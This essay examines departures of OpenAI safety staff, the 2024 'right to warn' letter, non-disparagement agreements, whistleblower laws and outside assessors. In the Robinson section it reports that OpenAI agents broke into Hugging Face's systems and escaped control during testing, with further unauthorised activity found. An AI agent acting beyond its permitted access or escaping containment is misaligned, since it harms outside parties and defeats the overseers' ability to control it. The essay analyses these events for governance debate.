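Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had advised its executives and board on "AGI readiness", by which he meant the ability to develop and govern increasingly capable AI safely. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either.

Brundage immediately added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree with this, and that being unready now is different from being on track to be unready when it matters. He wanted to publish more freely than the company allowed, and he thought the public would reasonably discount policy advice from someone on its payroll. He encouraged others to work there. OpenAI wished him well and offered him funding and early access to models, which he hesitated to accept because he feared compromising his independence.

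Meyer suspected another motive. OpenAI had been hiring senior policy staff who took over parts of Brundage's job, and its new chief economist had just taken charge of his economics group. That may have played a part, but Brundage doesn't describe it as a grievance in his post.

After Brundage left, OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams, as it had done with superalignment five months earlier. Rosie Campbell soon resigned as well, writing that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", as Futurism reported. Some of Brundage's projects were to go to a new Mission Alignment team, but OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026, according to a Platformer report relayed by the newsletter Memorandum. The Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could help cause catastrophes, survived but kept changing leaders, as Obsolete's *Top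 OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. Research can survive one reorganisation, but after several in two years, OpenAI's assurance that the work continues elsewhere is harder to accept without evidence.

### David Robinson and the nuclear comparison

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for handling catastrophic risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he argued that AI companies needed safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power.

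Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the systems' capabilities. As examples, he noted that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI kept discovering more unauthorised activity.

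Robinson argued that nuclear plants and busy airports use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot become a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. The fullest quotations are in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which took them from the technology site TechCrunch.

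Leike and Robinson both thought the rush to release products was making OpenAI less careful. Leike complained about a budget and about research into systems that did not yet exist. Robinson described able, hard-working colleagues "sprinting" from launch to launch with no time to consider large changes, a problem that more chips for a research team would not have fixed. In his essay, he also in effect attacked the tight feedback loop that Altman and Brockman had defended in 2024 as the way to make AI safe. Robinson had worked inside that loop and thought it was now too dangerous to rely on.

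Leike and Robinson also disagreed about the remedy. In his parting message, Leike told employees he believed they could change the culture themselves. By 2026, Robinson was looking for "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company.

The nuclear comparison is limited because engineers understand fairly well how a reactor fails, so they know what the backup systems must do. Robinson himself called the industry's measures of whether AI matches human values "coarse". Redundancy and careful planning could still have helped with a failure like the Hugging Face breach, where the task was to contain an agent in its test environment. They would help much less with the superalignment problem, because several layers of checks can all miss a fault that nobody knows how to recognise.

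OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It promised tighter security in its research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that OpenAI had indeed shelved the launch of its Astra model that same week after it failed the company's own safety tests. But Robinson was worried about agents that escaped control during testing, and a decision not to release a model comes too late to prevent that. The security measures are more relevant to that concern, but OpenAI had only promised them.

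### How much a resignation proves

Soon after Leike left, the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the departures were themselves alarming. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, with the best models to study and enormous resources. People who believed the danger was deadly serious would give that up only if the company had abandoned its commitment to safety. He thought it unlikely that the work had become obsolete, because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to well-paid jobs making AI more capable.

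Salib is right that they gave something up by leaving, but he overstates how much. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own company, so none of them had to stop working on safe AI. Their choices suggest they expected to do better work elsewhere, which is bad for OpenAI but a weaker conclusion than Salib's. Brundage's case fits his argument even less well, because he left to be independent and recommended OpenAI to others.

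Counts of departures combine all these motives. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Some departures are also dismissals. Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's account of three dismissals. The three belonged to the safety team and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they are not evidence that the three researchers had lost confidence in OpenAI.

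It is just as hard to know why those who stay keep quiet. Some are presumably satisfied, while others may think they can do more good inside or may fear losing their shares. Those who speak up have seen only part of the company. Leike knew what his team asked for and did not get, but that gave him no special knowledge of how well OpenAI tested its next product. Robinson knew the launch process well but still had to judge whether it was careful enough.

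Their most useful statements are therefore those that other people can check. Hugging Face can confirm or dispute an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI could settle most of the argument about the 20% pledge by publishing how much computing power it allocated to alignment research between July 2023 and May 2024, and on which chips.

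## The right to warn letter and protection for whistleblowers

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, few people outside OpenAI knew how much its departing employees could lose by speaking up. The company asked them to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. If they refused, they risked losing their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned.

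When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned, he learned that he had 60 days to sign or lose his equity, according to his public statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI #8*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the equity was worth nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and he did not sign. Even those who signed could lose their equity if they later criticised the company.

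Companies often pay departing staff for their silence, but usually by offering something beyond what they have already earned. OpenAI offered Leopold Aschenbrenner, a superalignment researcher it had dismissed, nearly $1 million in equity he had not yet earned in exchange for signing, and he refused. In Kokotajlo's case, however, it threatened to take back compensation for work he had already done.

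The papers also barred signers from disclosing that the agreements existed. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, found that even after the company released him from his non-disparagement agreement, he needed permission to mention that it had existed. The news site Vox revealed the practice in mid-May 2024, the same week Sutskever and Leike resigned, and then published leaked documents.

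OpenAI retreated within days, but its emails to former employees differed. In some, the company said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while in others it released people from the non-disparagement clause outright. Beth Barnes, a former employee who founded the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, was still confident that OpenAI had widely withdrawn the clause. She knew of exceptions where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other, including Sutskever's agreement, which may help to explain his warm words on leaving.

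OpenAI also dropped a term in its onboarding documents that let it take vested equity from anyone it dismissed for breaching confidentiality. It kept some influence over former staff because they could sell their shares only in sales the company arranged. In at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million in shares each, and current employees up to $10 million. OpenAI said everyone now got the same terms. It did not promise to keep them equal, saying only that it did "not expect to change" this.

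### The letter of 4 June 2024

Robins-Early reported in the Guardian that eleven current and former OpenAI workers and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had earlier worked at Anthropic, signed the open letter. The list of signatories that VentureBeat printed with the full text confirms this. Seven people signed by name, and the other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

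Robins-Early stressed the lack of safety oversight and the letter's call to protect whistleblowers, and judged the letter to be one of the most public warnings from inside a secretive industry. That judgement is reasonable because four current employees signed the letter, while most earlier warnings had come from people who were leaving. But those four were a tiny part of OpenAI's workforce, so the letter is poor evidence of what their colleagues thought.

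The signatories began with dangers that AI companies had themselves acknowledged, from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. The companies knew far more than anyone else about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They also had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome them. This clearly referred to OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had dismissed Altman seven months earlier but failed to keep him out. Without effective oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies.

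### The four demands

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No non-disparagement agreements about risk.** A company would neither make nor enforce a ban on criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism through vested equity.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, and could verify that the process protected their identity.
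3. **Open criticism.** They could also raise concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **Protection for disclosing confidential information.** A company would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last of these drew the most serious objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in principle but thought the letter gave safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. Some secrets from AI laboratories are dangerous in themselves. He also feared damage to the trust that let employees talk freely about the risk of catastrophe as long as they kept confidences. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later publish what they heard.

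The signatories asked for less than "carte blanche". They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should use it first. Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that they wanted companies to build such a channel, which companies had little reason to do if they faced no consequences for not having one. Answering the point about meetings, Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

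Achiam's objection is stronger where the letter is vague. The signatories did not say who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed, so an employee who disliked the board's answer could claim that the channel had failed. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the letter, also thought this demand went too far and doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He suggested that a company might reasonably dismiss someone who leaks, but should not also sue them or shut them out of the industry.

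### When a danger breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. For example, they protect an employee who reports a fraud on investors to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In 2024 few laws governed how an AI company tested a model, so a dangerous release could be legal. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, argued that the right to report lawbreaking is of little use to someone who sees a danger that breaks no law.

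The whistleblower attorney Stephen Kohn thought the gap in legal protection was smaller than the signatories did. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reported Kohn's view that about 45 states, including California, have "public policy exceptions". American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason, but these exceptions let workers sue over a dismissal that goes against an important public interest. Kohn said they should cover someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe. If so, an AI worker who went to the authorities would have had some protection even in 2024. But Kohn was not describing reports to the press, and an employee would have to risk her job before finding out whether a court agreed.

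Suppose an engineer finds that her company's next model is unusually good at helping people break into hospital computer networks. Managers cut the safety tests from six weeks to one and set a launch date. No law requires the longer tests. Under the terms common in 2024, she could complain to her manager. If he did nothing, she could resign and sign away her right to criticise the company, or go to a newspaper and face dismissal, a lawsuit and the loss of her equity. The SEC could help only if the company had also misled investors. Each demand would give her something different:

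- Without a non-disparagement agreement, she could resign, call the company careless and keep her equity. Her confidentiality agreement would still cover the test results, so she could offer an opinion but little evidence.
- Through an anonymous channel, she could send the results themselves to the board, which could delay the launch. A regulator might have no power to stop a lawful release, but at least it would know about the danger.
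- A right to criticise openly would let her say in public, under her own name and while still employed, that managers had cut the tests and that she thought the model unsafe. She would have to leave out trade secrets.
- If the channel did not exist or had failed, protection for disclosing confidential information would let her publish evidence that the model helps hackers. She ought still to hold back any detail that would teach them how.

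Retaliation would be hard to prove even with all four in place. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor employees deciding whether to object to the next launch can tell which account is true.

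### OpenAI's answer, and the complaint about missing details

OpenAI replied to the letter with much the same assurance about its safety record that it gave two months later in response to Kokotajlo's count. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee run by directors and company safety leaders. The hotline existed before the letter, but it was a channel within the company, and the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns outside it.

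Casey Newton objected in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories accused companies of recklessness but described almost no reckless acts. He found one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton also thought the letter had "surprisingly little to say" about how to develop AI safely, though he conceded that agreements the signatories had made might forbid them to say more.

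Good evidence supports that concession. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements were among the biggest obstacles to criticism of AI laboratories, and said that fear of losing money under the non-disparagement clause had never affected her decisions. The clause matters only when criticism rests on public information, because confidentiality agreements already forbid criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company. OpenAI's withdrawal of the non-disparagement clause in May therefore did little to let people disclose the kind of detail Newton wanted in June.

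The one detail Kokotajlo gave was also confirmed. Microsoft admitted, after first denying it, that it had tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model, according to a letter to Altman published by Senator Warren's office (2024). The test took place in 2022, and it took a former employee's report and press attention to get Microsoft to admit it.

Confidentiality does not excuse all of the letter's missing details, though. Nothing in an employment contract stops a researcher from describing what safe development would look like, and Aschenbrenner published 165 pages on the dangers of superintelligence the same day as the letter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had signed without having anything in particular to warn about, because he thought every AI company should guarantee the right to warn. The signatories were asking for a procedure, which can be justified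 without a known danger. But the letter alone did not prove that OpenAI had done something dangerous.

### The complaint to the SEC and the questions from Congress

OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July 2024. Since no law dealt specifically with AI risks, they relied on a securities rule that bars companies from obstructing reports to the commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke it in four ways:

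- The ban on disparagement made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements themselves were confidential, even where their own terms broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The complainants wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI had already reformed, so that other companies would stop imposing a "code of silence". The SEC investigates in private, so outsiders would learn the result only if the agency brought a case or OpenAI disclosed the result itself. A victory would make it safer to report fraud, but it would not protect the engineer worried about hospitals unless her company had also deceived investors.

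On 31 July OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, which went further than some of its emails in May. It added that its staff handbook allowed reports to any government agency and prohibited retaliation. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman with questions that would have tested those assurances. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it, and whether the handbook or an employment agreement governed if the two conflicted. They gave Altman until 22 August to answer.

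Warren and Trahan mistakenly wrote that the open letter's signatories had announced they had "lost confidence" in OpenAI. Those words came from Kokotajlo's account of his own resignation. The letter addressed the whole industry and contained no such statement.

Two members of Congress can ask a company for documents but cannot force it to provide them, whereas a committee can issue a subpoena. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, the party of Warren and Trahan, won both chambers in November 2026 and that the incoming committee chairs, who will hold subpoena power, have promised to investigate AI companies.

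### California's law and the federal bill

California went furthest toward closing the legal gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger need not be illegal, but it must arise from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, so staff can now report breaches of it as violations of the law.

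Under SB 53, the engineer could take her test results to California's attorney general or a federal authority, as long as she had reasonable cause to think the hospital attacks could be that serious. She could also report the shortened tests if they broke the company's published framework. Large developers must give her an anonymous internal channel and tell her each month what they are doing about her report. The law meets much of the demand for an anonymous channel and voids contracts that would block those reports. But it covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper or an independent safety organisation, so it leaves out open criticism and the public disclosure of confidential information.

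The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees nationwide who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The reports could go to federal authorities or to people inside the company, and employees could not sign these rights away. Like SB 53, the act would not create a general right to go public. Sayidali and colleagues were still pressing Congress in August 2026 to expand the federal proposals. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

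### OpenAI's channels and the outside assessors

On 12 January, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy on raising concerns. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle hotline reports of possible violations and may pass some matters to a committee of the board. The policy still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI has made substantial changes on non-disparagement and reports to regulators, but employees still have no general right to take confidential evidence to an independent expert.

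That kind of contact was central to the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust", while the three warned that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns. They deny that their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he learned that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. If OpenAI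 had named an independent organisation that staff could freely consult, as the 2024 letter asked, both sides could at least have referred to an agreed rule.

OpenAI did bring in outsiders the following month. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that.

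OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may interview. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. An employee who wants to stay anonymous still cannot safely talk to the assessors, so they are almost useless as the independent channel the signatories had in mind.

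*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on what Apollo may publish. Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some such rule is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and a published error would damage everyone involved. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what the employee had said.

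Transluce has a better route to the board. OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information from its published report, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version, and Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. If Transluce reviewed the hospital engineer's test results, the directors could learn of the danger without her having to report it.
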